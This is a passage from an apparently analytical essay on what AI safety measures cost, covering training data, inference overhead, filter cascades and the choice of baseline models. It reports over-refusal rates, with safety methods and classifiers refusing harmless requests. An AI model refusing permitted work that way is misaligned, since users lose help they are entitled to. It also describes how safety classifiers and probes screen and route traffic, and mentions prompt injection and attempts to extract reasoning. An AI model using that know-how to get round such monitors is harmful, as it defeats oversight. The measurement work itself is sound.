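The most detailed public accounts come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its training data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with fine-tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. Safety prompts made up 11.8% of the fine-tuning prompts (110,983 of 939,344) and 15.0% of the prompts in the pool for DPO (63,695 of 425,145). The final stage had no safety prompts and rewarded only answers that a program could check, in mathematics and instruction following.

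Tice and colleagues used the data from Olmo 3's fine-tuning and DPO stages, so the safety shares given for their models, about 7% of conversations and just under 10% of preference pairs, also apply to that newer pipeline. Across the two pipelines, safety data makes up roughly 7–15% of the examples in the stages that include it.

The label "safety" covers more than refusing harmful requests. One of the three safety datasets in Tülu 3, CoCoNot, teaches the model to decline or question several kinds of request, including incomplete ones and ones that treat it as a person. Excluding CoCoNot lowers safety's share of fine-tuning to 10.6%. The other two datasets mix harmful prompts with harmless ones. The harmless prompts belong in the cost of safety because they prevent over-refusal that the harmful prompts might otherwise cause.

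These shares amount to very little money. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model took 64 GPUs for 50 hours, and DPO took the same number for 19 hours, for a total of 4,416 GPU-hours. If safety examples were of average length and the final DPO data had the same mix as the pool, safety accounted for about 560 of those GPU-hours. That is about $1,100 at $2 per H100-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use for Olmo 3.

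Lambert and colleagues also ran a rare comparison, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model again without the safety datasets. Its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed roughly the same. The full run took 192 GPU-hours, and the safety examples accounted for about 23 of them, worth less than $50. That figure excludes the cost of producing the data, and both versions had only supervised fine-tuning, with no preference training.

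Tülu 3 trained without safety data was still about as safe on these tests as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 75.2. This is probably partly because many of the remaining conversations contain answers by OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which OpenAI had already trained to refuse. If so, OpenAI paid for some of Tülu 3's safety, and neither safety's share of the training data nor the difference in cost between training with and without safety data would include that expense.

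Another weakness of charging by data is that it can bill safety for a stage that makes models less safe. Safety prompts made up 15% of the DPO pool, yet during this stage the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2, and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 94.4 to 89.0. The scores may have fallen because the AI judge that chose the preferred answers rated them for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but not separately for harmlessness.

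### Labels and red-teaming

Paying people to write examples and judge answers can cost far more than the chips. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank answers to some 33,000 prompts. To save money, it usually had only one contractor judge each comparison.

Text from a language model is much cheaper than text written by people. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a worked mathematics problem from a large model costs about $0.0002. That figure includes an unexplained discount on the tokens. At the paper's stated price of $2.40 per million tokens and length of 250 tokens, the cost would be $0.0006. Even at the higher figure, generating one example for each of Tülu 3's fine-tuning safety prompts would cost about $67. If a contractor earning $20 an hour spent five minutes on each example, the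 bill would be about $185,000, more than 150 times the cost of the GPU-hours above. Safety answers may be longer than mathematics solutions and need more checking, but no plausible correction would close the gap between $67 and $185,000.

Using a cheaper AI judge seems to lower scores only slightly. Lambert and colleagues had five models judge the same 10,000 prompts and trained a model on each set of judgments. The trained models' average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3, and their safety scores from 61.6 to 62.8.

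The cost of red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did) is easier to attribute. A developer with no interest in safety would not pay for it, so all three rules count the whole amount as a safety cost. The same is true of pay for staff who write refusal policies. Software for preference training is used for safety and for every other training goal, and the difference rule counts only the cost of the parts that the developer would not otherwise have built.

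### Failed runs, staff and calendar time

Developers also pay for many runs that never become products. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models, including pretraining, accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. On these estimates, for every dollar spent on final runs, the companies spent another $3.40 to $9.40 on compute for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The estimates have wide error bars. For example, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% if its video models are excluded from final runs but still counted in total spending.

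A developer's own records are a better guide to how much experimentation adds to the cost of safety than a fixed multiplier. Lambert and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model from three random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training) and kept the best result, so that stage took at least 9,600 GPU-hours, three times the figure for the final run. Every repetition included the safety examples, so the cost of safety also tripled and its share stayed at 11.8%. Multiplying the cost of a safety run by four or ten would assume that safety work needs as much experimentation per dollar of final training as the rest of the company's research, and nothing in the spending data supports that.

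In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guesses that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. This is several times the 1.8% share of compute because it also counts people and software. The gap in dollars may be wider than the percentages suggest, because GPT-3's development cost more than its final training run. If that run was a tenth of the total, which is roughly OpenAI's 2024 proportion for compute, Leike's range would equal 50–200% of the cost of the run. This is speculative, but it suggests that a compute figure covers only a small part of the expense. Leike leaves out research toward a general solution for future AI systems because he thinks today's models do not need it, and a safety budget for a particular model should leave it out too.

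Safety work adds calendar time only if something else has to wait for it. A developer can collect safety data during pretraining without delaying the release. Olmo 3's post-training took nine days, so removing a tenth of the examples would save less than a day, even if time fell in proportion. Red-teaming the finished model, however, can't start until training ends, and any problems it uncovers may require another round of training. If Olmo 3's entire cluster had stood idle for a week in the meantime, that would have cost about $344,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, an eighth of the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues give for the whole project. A developer with other work for the chips would avoid most of that expense but not the delay.

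## What safety adds to the cost of each answer

A developer trains a model once but pays for its answers as long as people use it. Preference-based safety training changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number, N, so each token still takes about 2N FLOP and costs the same as it would from the helpful-only counterpart. The cost per answer can still change, because the model may write longer or shorter answers, spend tokens reasoning about whether to comply, or refuse a harmless request that the user then sends again. Methods that apply preferences while the model is answering also add computation, as do filters that run alongside it.

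### Four measures of one answer's cost

Suppose someone sends a 7-billion-parameter model a 1,000-token description of the bank-robber board game and gets 400 tokens of rules back. At 14 billion FLOPs per token, the FLOP count for all 1,400 tokens is 19.6 trillion. If the chip reads the prompt at 40% of an H100's peak speed and then generates a token every 20 milliseconds, the time to first token (the wait before any text appears) is about 0.06 seconds, and the total latency (the wait for the whole answer) is about 8 seconds.

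Price per completed task is the money spent on all attempts, divided by the number of tasks that end in a usable answer. If each attempt costs a tenth of a cent and one request in 20 needs a second attempt, a thousand completed tasks cost $1.05 instead of $1.00. These retries don't change the FLOP count or the two waiting times for a single answer.

A safety method can have little effect on one of these measures while multiplying another. A filter that reads the finished answer before releasing it might add little to the total latency, but it raises the time to first token from 0.06 seconds to more than 8. The delay would annoy someone in a chat window but make no difference to a company processing documents overnight.

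### Longer and shorter answers

Safety training often shortens the answers of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they reply. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports average answer lengths for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after five kinds of safety training. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the original model averaged 7,554 tokens, and the averages for the safety-trained versions ranged from 3,449 to 6,540. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the average fell by 0.1% to 21%.

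The overhead on the science questions was therefore negative, with answers using 13% to 54% fewer tokens. But a model that uses half as many tokens may also get more answers wrong, so a report should give accuracy beside length. The paper describes the token counts of its own two methods as comparable to the original model's, although one method shortened the 8-billion-parameter model's science answers by 31%. The other lengthened the 32-billion-parameter model's science answers by 25%, so even the direction of the change can depend on the model.

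Training a model to reason about safety can also add tokens. *ReasAlign* (2026) trains a model to reason about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. The trained model used more tokens in most cases than a defense that does not reason, though hardly any more on one pair of tests and fewer on AlpacaEval2, a test of general instruction following. The comparison counts only tasks the models completed. This keeps short failures from lowering the average but leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which the price per completed task would include.

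### Reasoning about whether to refuse

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested how much of a reasoning model's thinking affects its decision to refuse. They gave harmful and harmless prompts to four open models with up to 20 billion parameters, cut the reasoning off after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each point. After 20% of the reasoning, the eight answers already agreed almost every time on whether to refuse.

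If a model thinks for 1,000 tokens about a borderline request, the last 800 would then rarely change the decision. On the 7-billion-parameter model above, those tokens take 11 trillion FLOP and 16 seconds. The model can use them to plan its answer to a harmless prompt, but they seem to do little for safety. When the researchers compared the models with thinking on and off, 70–97% of prompts had the same outcome, and no model improved on both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

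*RAPO* (2026) argues for more safety reasoning, on the grounds that a one-sentence judgment is unreliable when a prompt disguises its purpose. Its method trains models to match the amount of safety analysis to the risk. When Ri and colleagues tested this method on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compliance with harmful prompts fell from 86.9% to 34.7%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.0% to 35.0%. (They chose difficult harmful prompts, so the compliance rates are not typical of ordinary use.) With that many more refusals, having to repeat requests would probably burden users more than the extra reasoning tokens would.

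Published overheads for safety reasoning depend on the unit used. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) inserts short safety reflections while the model is thinking and tries several continuations after each. It reports an overhead ratio of 1.10 when the continuations can be any length and 1.01 when each is limited to 25 tokens. But without the limit, the average number of tokens rose from 1,019 to 3,634. The ratio probably measures time per token, which hardly changes when a chip generates several continuations at once. In FLOP, the overhead without the limit would be closer to 250% than to 10%.

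### Refusals and second attempts

A 40-token refusal can cost nearly as much as a full answer, because the model still has to read the request. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service and found an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The list price of the model they studied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An average exchange therefore cost 6.7 cents, and a 40-token refusal would have cost 5.9 cents, or 87% as much. If the model wrongly refused 1% of requests and each succeeded on the second attempt, the price per completed task would rise by about 0.9%. Caching reduces this increase considerably when the second attempt reuses the same text.

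The best-documented second attempts happen after an outside filter blocks a request, not after the model refuses because of its training. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for biology and cybersecurity, among other subjects. If a filter blocks a request, the developer's software can send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected the rates that independent testers recorded. The older model took over on about 8% of tasks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the filters intervened on about 35% in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

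Those rates are high partly because the tests contain many science questions. Vals AI, another tester, scored Fable 5 at 75.14% on its general index when it allowed second attempts and 74.92% when it counted every refusal as a failure. The same change lowered the score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, from 93.18% to 55.56%. A company doing ordinary office work would hardly notice the filters. A laboratory might find almost half of its questions unanswered unless it set up the second model.

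A customer's bill for a blocked request depends on the billing rules as well as the computation. In June 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained that Anthropic did not charge for input if the block came before any output. Storing the conversation afresh for the fallback model normally costs 1.25 or 2 times the ordinary input price, but Anthropic charged only 10% of the ordinary price. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the customer paid for the equivalent of 10,000 tokens instead of at least 125,000.

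Anthropic has since started charging for some requests that a filter blocks before any output. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that, as of September 2026, this applies to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and includes requests blocked for biology or for trying to extract the model's reasoning, but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards and applies where its filters are least often wrong. Customers now pay for harmless biology requests that get blocked, so their price per completed task rises even if the filter's computing cost stays the same.

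### Best-of-n

A developer can also leave the weights alone and apply preferences to each answer. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. For a prompt of P tokens, answers of L tokens, a model with N parameters and a reward model with R, the computation is:

2(N + R) · (P + nL)

This assumes that each model reads the prompt once and caches it. An ordinary answer takes 2N · (P + L) FLOP. If the prompt is short and the reward model is as large as the main one, best-of-n takes about 2n times as many, or 16 times for n = 8. A longer prompt lowers the ratio because all the answers share it. For the board game request, which has a 1,000-token prompt, choosing the best of eight answers takes 118 trillion FLOP, six times as many as a single answer.

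Scoring makes up half of that arithmetic but takes very little of the time, because it uses the chip far more efficiently than generation does. *DARC* (2026) timed a method of this kind with an 8-billion-parameter model and found that generating the candidates took 96.5–99.7% of the total time. The method also scores reworded versions of each candidate to estimate how much people would disagree about it, which added only about 2% to the latency. A developer can therefore make the scores more reliable in far less extra time than it would take to generate more candidates.

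If the chip has room to generate all eight answers together, the total latency hardly rises. But the user sees nothing until the slowest answer is complete and the reward model has scored all eight, so the time to first token rises from 0.06 seconds to slightly more than 8 seconds.

In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) cut total latency by up to 28% by using a small model to draft candidates for a larger one. They tested the method on mathematics and other reasoning problems, not on safety.

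### Reward-guided decoding

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward model while the answer is still being written. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual rule for scoring a candidate for the next token:

score(y_t) = log π₀(y_t | x, y_<t) + w · r(x, y_≤t)

Here π₀ is the unchanged model, x is the prompt, y_<t is the answer so far, y_≤t is the answer with the candidate token added, and w is the weight on the reward. Choosing tokens in proportion to e^score multiplies each token's original probability by e^(wr), much as ideal RLHF training multiplies the probability of a whole answer by e^(r/β). If the answer to the bank robbery request has reached "First, you will need," a good reward model gives most continuations low scores, which steers the text elsewhere.

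The reward model usually scores the text once for each of the language model's k most likely next tokens. With caching, each token of the answer takes 2N + 2kR FLOP. If k = 10 and the two models are the same size, this is 22N, or 11 times the usual amount. Adding a separate cost model for harm, as in Safe RLHF, would bring it to 42N.

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward guidance slows generation, using a model of about 1 billion parameters and a reward model of the same size. The unguided model took 2 minutes to write 100 summaries. Three existing guided methods took 29 to 32 minutes, with about 600 calls to the reward model for each 60-token summary. That is about 15 times as long (between 11 and 22 times, allowing for rounding in the reported minutes), so the 10 reward calls per token account for most of the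 slowdown. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a similar time for one of the three methods, averaging 14 seconds per prompt.

The paper's own reward model scores every possible next token in one call, which removes k from the formula and leaves 4N. Generating the same 100 summaries with it took 5 minutes. CARDS, a method that scores longer segments and rewrites the poor ones, took 17 minutes. It made even fewer calls to the reward model but more than five times as many to the main model.

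Models trained with DPO or PPO took 2 minutes, the same as the untrained model. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average reward was 1.73 for DPO, 1.92 for PPO, 1.80 for the single-call method and 1.18 for the untrained model. With 50 prompts and standard errors of around 0.2, these scores are too imprecise to rank the three approaches, but the difference in speed is clear.

For the board game request, the methods compare as follows, using the same chip speeds as before and reward models with 7 billion parameters.

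| | Ordinary answer | Best of 8 | Guided decoding, 10 candidates per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 19.6 trillion | 118 trillion | 90 trillion |
| Time to first token | 0.06 s | 8.2 s | 0.1–0.3 s |
| Total latency | 8 s | 8.2 s | 16–88 s |

The lower times for guided decoding assume that the chip scores all ten candidates together, and the higher times assume that it scores them one after another. The slowdown Rashid and colleagues measured is closer to the higher figure. Best-of-n delays the start of the answer, while guided decoding slows all of it, so a developer who reported only one of the two waiting times could make either method seem to add almost no delay.

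Both methods avoid the compute of updating the model, but the compute they add to each answer soon cancels that saving. PPO takes about 20N FLOP per answer token in training, and guided decoding with ten candidates adds 20N to every token that users receive. Guided decoding would therefore use as much compute as training on 100,000 answers after serving about 100,000 answers of the same length. The single-call reward model, which adds only 2N, would take about a million. Repeated update passes and failed training runs would raise both numbers several times, but a popular service would still reach them quickly. Guided decoding makes more sense for a model with few users, or for a developer whose preferences change too often to retrain.

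Some newer methods intervene less often. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) steers the text only where the model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain. It took about as long as best-of-n on answers of up to 150 tokens and was among the fastest methods on tests that need longer answers. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which mixes a safety-trained model's predictions into those of another model, ran 4.6 to 6.6 times slower than the unprotected model at its default setting. Its fastest setting was about 2 times slower and kept roughly 80% of the safety benefit.

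### Filters outside the model

A filter checks the request, the answer or both, and leaves the model unchanged. Anthropic's 2025 system used two classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one the classifiers protected. One classifier checked the user's input, and the other scored the answer at every token, so the system could show users the text while the model was writing it and stop partway if the score rose too high.

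The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of inference, based on token prices rather than timing. At Haiku's list price of $0.80 per million input tokens, having the classifiers read the average exchange of 19,323 input and 607 output tokens cost about 1.6 cents. The protected model cost 6.7 cents, so the overhead was 24%, which matches the published figure.

Reading the input a second time accounts for 97% of this overhead, so the percentage depends on how long the prompts and answers are. With a 500-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer, the same classifiers would add about 6%, because most of the bill would be for writing the answer, which costs far more per token than reading. The percentage would also fall if the classifiers protected a more expensive model.

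After Sharma and colleagues tuned the classifiers within fixed limits on false alarms, the system refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Each wrongly blocked conversation raises the price per completed task, just as a refusal by the model does.

An overhead of 24% is much lower than that of best-of-n or guided decoding, but filters do not always have a low overhead. In the *ALIGNBEAM* tests, a set-up with LlamaGuard, an open classifier from Meta, was about as slow as ALIGNBEAM's default. The researchers ran all the defenses in the same test software, on one GPU, at a setting that suited ALIGNBEAM, so the result probably overstates the delay from a filter that reads each answer once.

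### A probe that screens everything

Most conversations are obviously harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. A cascade runs a lighter check on every conversation and the compute-intensive classifier only on those the check flags as suspicious. If the check uses c₁ compute per conversation, the classifier uses c₂, and the check flags a share e of conversations, the average compute per conversation is c₁ + e · c₂.

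In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a cascade of two language models, in which a small classifier screened all traffic and passed roughly 10% to a larger one. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run, so the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the larger one on everything. The small classifier accounted for 77% of that total, which made it the obvious part to replace.

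Its replacement is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the protected model has already computed while processing the conversation. The researchers estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 FLOP per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion FLOP per token, about 21,000 times as much.

In the finished system, the probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. A false alarm by the probe uses a little extra computation instead of causing a refusal, so the developer can set the probe to flag conversations readily. If the board game request mentions robbers often enough to trigger the probe, the classifier can still let the answer through.

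*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar cascade at Google, with a different rule for passing queries on. An expensive language model gets only the queries whose probe scores fall in a band around the decision threshold, so a query with a clearly harmful score is not passed on. Beyond a point, sending more queries to the language model increased errors as well as cost, although the error bars were too wide to rank the combinations with confidence.

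### Reading the 3.5% and the 87%

Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs in one table. They give each design's overhead as a percentage of the overhead of the older design, which has separate classifiers for inputs and outputs.

| Design | Overhead relative to the older design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
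| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The steps above reproduce the last overhead figure. The larger classifier accounted for 23% of the first cascade's cost, or 6.4 of the 27.8 points. Replacing the small classifier with the probe leaves only those 6.4 points, and sending 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier instead of 10% reduces them to 3.5.

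The 3.5% is a share of the older filter's overhead, not of the cost of running the model. If that overhead was about 23.7%, as in 2025, the new system adds 3.5% of 23.7%, or 0.8%. This is close to the figure in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which is roughly 1% added compute. The comparison is approximate because the older design in the table differs somewhat from the 2025 system. Anthropic's 1% also assumes traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model because the classifier would cost just as much to run.

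The refusal rate fell from 0.073% with the older design in the table to 0.050% with the new one, a drop of 32%, or 230 fewer refusals per million requests. Anthropic describes the new rate as an 87% drop, which would be 3,300 fewer per million, but this compares it with the 0.38% rate from 2025, which came from different classifiers and a different sample of traffic.

The probe cut computation eightfold compared with the cascade of two language models, but it also raised the refusal rate from 0.036% to 0.050%. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower.

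## Choosing the model to compare against

The capability loss from safety training is the baseline's score minus the safety-trained model's score, so its size depends on the choice of baseline. Changing the baseline can double the loss, erase it or turn it into a gain, even though users get the same model.

### Five possible baselines

Comparing the post-trained model with the pretrained model shows whether post-training as a whole, from instruction following to refusals, raised or lowered the model's ability. Testers usually put a few solved questions in the pretrained model's prompt to show what kind of answer should come next. Without them, the pretrained model would look less capable than it is, because it might not answer in the expected form even when it is able to answer the question.

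Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model. Comparing against this model shows the combined effect of preference training for helpfulness and harmlessness. The developer already has it, so the comparison requires no extra training.

A helpful-only model shows what the harmlessness training alone changed, but it requires a second preference-training run.

To make a neutral-data control, the developer further trains the helpful-only model on data unrelated to safety, for as long as the safety training lasted. The control shows how much capability the model would have lost from any further training.

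The last option is a model with no safety training and a prompt that tells it to refuse harmful requests. Comparing against it shows whether safety training reduces capability more or less than written instructions do. Askell and colleagues used an early version of this, with a long prompt. A prompt needs no training, but the model has to take it into account in every answer.

### How the baseline changes the sign

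Suppose a safety-trained model answers 68% of the questions on a general test correctly. The table gives invented scores for the five baselines on the same test.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Capability loss of the safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with examples in the prompt | 60 | −8 |
| Fine-tuned | 66 | −2 |
| Helpful-only | 70 | +2 |
| Neutral-data control | 69 | +1 |
| Helpful-only, with safety instructions in the prompt | 67 | −1 |

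Fine-tuning added six points, helpfulness training added four, and harmlessness training took away two. The developer could truthfully report an eight-point gain over the pretrained model, and a critic a two-point loss from the model before harmlessness training.

Fine-tuning and helpfulness training had already added ten points, so comparing with the pretrained model would hide any loss from harmlessness training smaller than that. Comparing with the fine-tuned model would hide any loss smaller than four points. Comparing with the helpful-only model shows the two-point loss but not its cause. The neutral-data control shows that one point came from further training of any kind and the other from the safety data.

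That control can also understate how much safety training lowers the score. If the developer trained the model further only for safety, users get a model that scores 68 instead of 70, and safety training accounts for both lost points. The one-point figure is right only if the developer would have done the extra training anyway, with other data.

The comparison with the prompted model favors training by one point, but this means little unless the two models are about equally safe.

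### What a neutral-data control needs

Further training can reduce a model's capability because it changes parameters that earlier skills depend on. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat much of the alignment tax as this kind of forgetting. They also list other possible causes, including the choice of data, the optimizer's settings and badly calibrated refusals.

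Their results show that ordinary data can do more damage than safety data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model on 10,000 safety examples, and its score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, stayed at 34.18%. When they mixed in 10,000 general examples from the UltraFeedback dataset, the score fell to 23.57%. Someone who saw only the second result might have blamed safety training for the loss of more than ten points. But the effect was not consistent. With DPO, the model trained on the mixture scored slightly higher on GPQA than the model trained on safety data alone.

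A neutral-data control would train on the general examples alone, so the mixture doesn't qualify because it also contains the safety data. The control should share the safety-trained model's starting point, algorithm and learning rate. It should also train for equally long, which the developer can define by number of examples or by amount of text. In this study the safety examples came to 4 million tokens and the general examples to about 21 million. A control with the same number of examples would therefore process about five times as much text, while one with the same amount of text would see only about a fifth as many examples. The developer can run both if the budget allows, and otherwise should report which quantity was equal.

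The neutral data also should not teach the skill being tested. A control trained on programming problems would do better on a coding test, which would make the loss from safety training look larger than it was. Preference pairs from general conversation are a better choice for most tests, though no dataset is neutral for all of them.

The control is worth having mainly because the two kinds of loss have different remedies. To reduce forgetting, the developer can lower the learning rate, train for fewer steps or mix in pretraining text, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. If the safety data itself is the problem, the model may be refusing harmless test questions or answering them too briefly. In that case, adding more examples of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, like the bank-robber board game, is more likely to help.

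### What two recent papers subtract from

Sun, Zhang and colleagues define the alignment tax as

Δ = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is a score on general tests, θ_pre is the pretrained model and θ_safe is the model after safety training. Their experiments, however, start from the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and their tables compare each trained model with those. Meta and Alibaba had already trained these models to follow instructions and to refuse some harmful requests. Before any new training, the Llama model scored 56.59 and the Qwen model 44.83 on StrongReject, a test of how models respond to harmful prompts, on which a higher score is safer.

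The tables therefore show the capability lost to additional safety training. Any capability that Meta or Alibaba gave up in the first round is already missing from the baseline, so it isn't counted in the loss. Applying the formula as written would create the opposite problem, because the benefits of the companies' instruction training would offset the loss and might turn it into a gain.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, start from reasoning models. They define the safety tax as

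T = max( J(θ₀) − J(θ), 0 )

where J is performance on harmless reasoning tasks, θ₀ is the reasoning model before safety training and θ is the model afterwards. This matches the models in their experiments, but it records every gain as zero. If a harmless method scores one point lower on one test and one point higher on another by chance, its average loss is zero. Setting the gain to zero before averaging makes that half a point. It is better to report negative losses as they are.

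A larger problem is that the training also includes mathematics, coding and other reasoning data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, was 92.80 before training and 93.06 after. When the researchers left out the reasoning data, it fell to 90.60. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the score fell from 39.76 to 33.73 with the reasoning data and to 30.13 without it. By the definition, there is no tax on MATH-500, but practice in reasoning probably made up for a loss of about two points. A fairer baseline would be the same model trained on the reasoning data alone. That model would probably score higher than the original, which would make the measured loss larger.

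Sun, Liu and colleagues use a baseline of this kind in their mathematics. At each training step, they compare the combined update with the update the model would have received from the reasoning data alone. For small steps the difference in reasoning performance is about

−η · ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

where η is the learning rate and g_s and g_r are the gradients for safety and reasoning. The product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative when the gradients conflict, so the tax is then positive. Their method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient. This comparison isolates the effect of safety within one step, but the published scores still compare the finished model with the original one.

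Neither paper uses a helpful-only baseline, so neither measures the full cost of making a helpful assistant harmless. Their figures also cannot be compared with each other, even though both papers use the word "tax".

### Equal tuning effort

A comparison with a suitable baseline can still be unfair if the developer puts less work into the baseline. In "A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO", Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) criticize the common practice of searching for the best settings for a new method and comparing it with an older one at fixed default settings.

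The advantage from such a search can be as large as the loss in question. Suppose that scores vary from one choice of settings to another with a standard deviation of one point, following a normal distribution, and that two methods are equally good on average. The best of nine runs with one method will then score about 1.5 points higher, on average, than a single run with the other. In the invented example, nine tries at the safety-trained model and only one at the helpful-only model could hide most of the two-point loss. (Testing the chosen model on fresh questions removes any part of the advantage that came from luck on the test, but not the part that came from better settings.)

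Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU-hours to compare DPO, SimPO and their own version of DPO, which adjusts for answer length. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on safety and helpfulness data with many combinations of settings, and a separate reward model scored the answers. At their best settings, the three methods had average scores within about 0.05 points of each other.

The methods differed more away from their best settings. When the researchers compared the best models, DPO's answer beat SimPO's on 47.5% of prompts. At the 75th percentile of each method's runs, DPO won on only 44.3%. Many DPO runs did not improve on the fine-tuned model. A developer who can do only a few runs should therefore look at typical results as well as the best ones.

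Even this comparison did not give every method the same number of tuning runs. The researchers tried 24 combinations of the two settings specific to SimPO, but five values of β for DPO. They widened each range until performance leveled off or became erratic, which is a reasonable rule but doesn't ensure an equal number of runs. A report should therefore state both the range of settings and the number of runs.

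Developers should also use the same criterion to choose the best run for each model. In experiments by Mahadik and colleagues on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best learning rate was five times as high for tests with fixed answers as for chat quality. If a developer tuned the helpful-only model for chat and the safety-trained model for test scores, the comparison on those tests would favor the safety-trained model.

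Validation loss, the training objective measured on examples held back from training, was not a good substitute for the combined benchmarks. Across the five Qwen3 sizes, the settings with the lowest validation loss were on average about halfway between the best and worst settings on those benchmarks.

### Equal prompts and answer formats

Both models should get the same questions, the same number of solved examples and the same limit on answer length. Safety training often shortens a reasoning model's answers, so a low limit would cut off more of the baseline's answers and lower its score.

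The same format can still be harder for one model than for another. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) describes tests of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at several points during its pretraining. On analogy problems, the model had to either produce an answer or choose between given answers, and it showed the ability earlier in training when it only had to choose. The measured difference between an early and a late version of OLMo therefore depended partly on the answer format, even though both versions took the same test.

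The same can happen when a pretrained model and a safety-trained assistant are both given a test written as a conversation, since only the assistant was trained to converse. Testing in more than one format shows whether the loss depends on the format. If safety training lowers a score on written answers but not on multiple choice, the model may still have the knowledge but express it differently.

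These problems are much harder to detect when the baseline score comes from another paper. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, generally avoids comparing numbers across papers when differences in procedure changed what the numbers measured. Developers should also avoid such comparisons by retesting the baseline alongside the new model.

### Equal familiarity with the test

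A model can score higher on a test because it was trained on that kind of task, even if its training data didn't include the test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured this effect in 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

Models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after accounting for pretraining compute. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples and 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and neither difference remained statistically significant. This suggests that the newer models had already been trained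 on similar data.

They also tested this explanation directly by fine-tuning only some of the older models, which gave those models a similar lead over the rest. Fine-tuning all of them removed the lead. The newer models had become better at multiple choice without necessarily having more knowledge. On two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, they had no clear lead when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers, but they had a large lead when the same questions were presented as multiple choice.

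The systems are old, but any baseline with different training data has the same problem. It is worst for the pretrained baseline, because post-training data often contains questions and answers in the style of the tests. A helpful-only model trained on the same helpfulness data reduces the problem the most, which is another reason to prefer that baseline.

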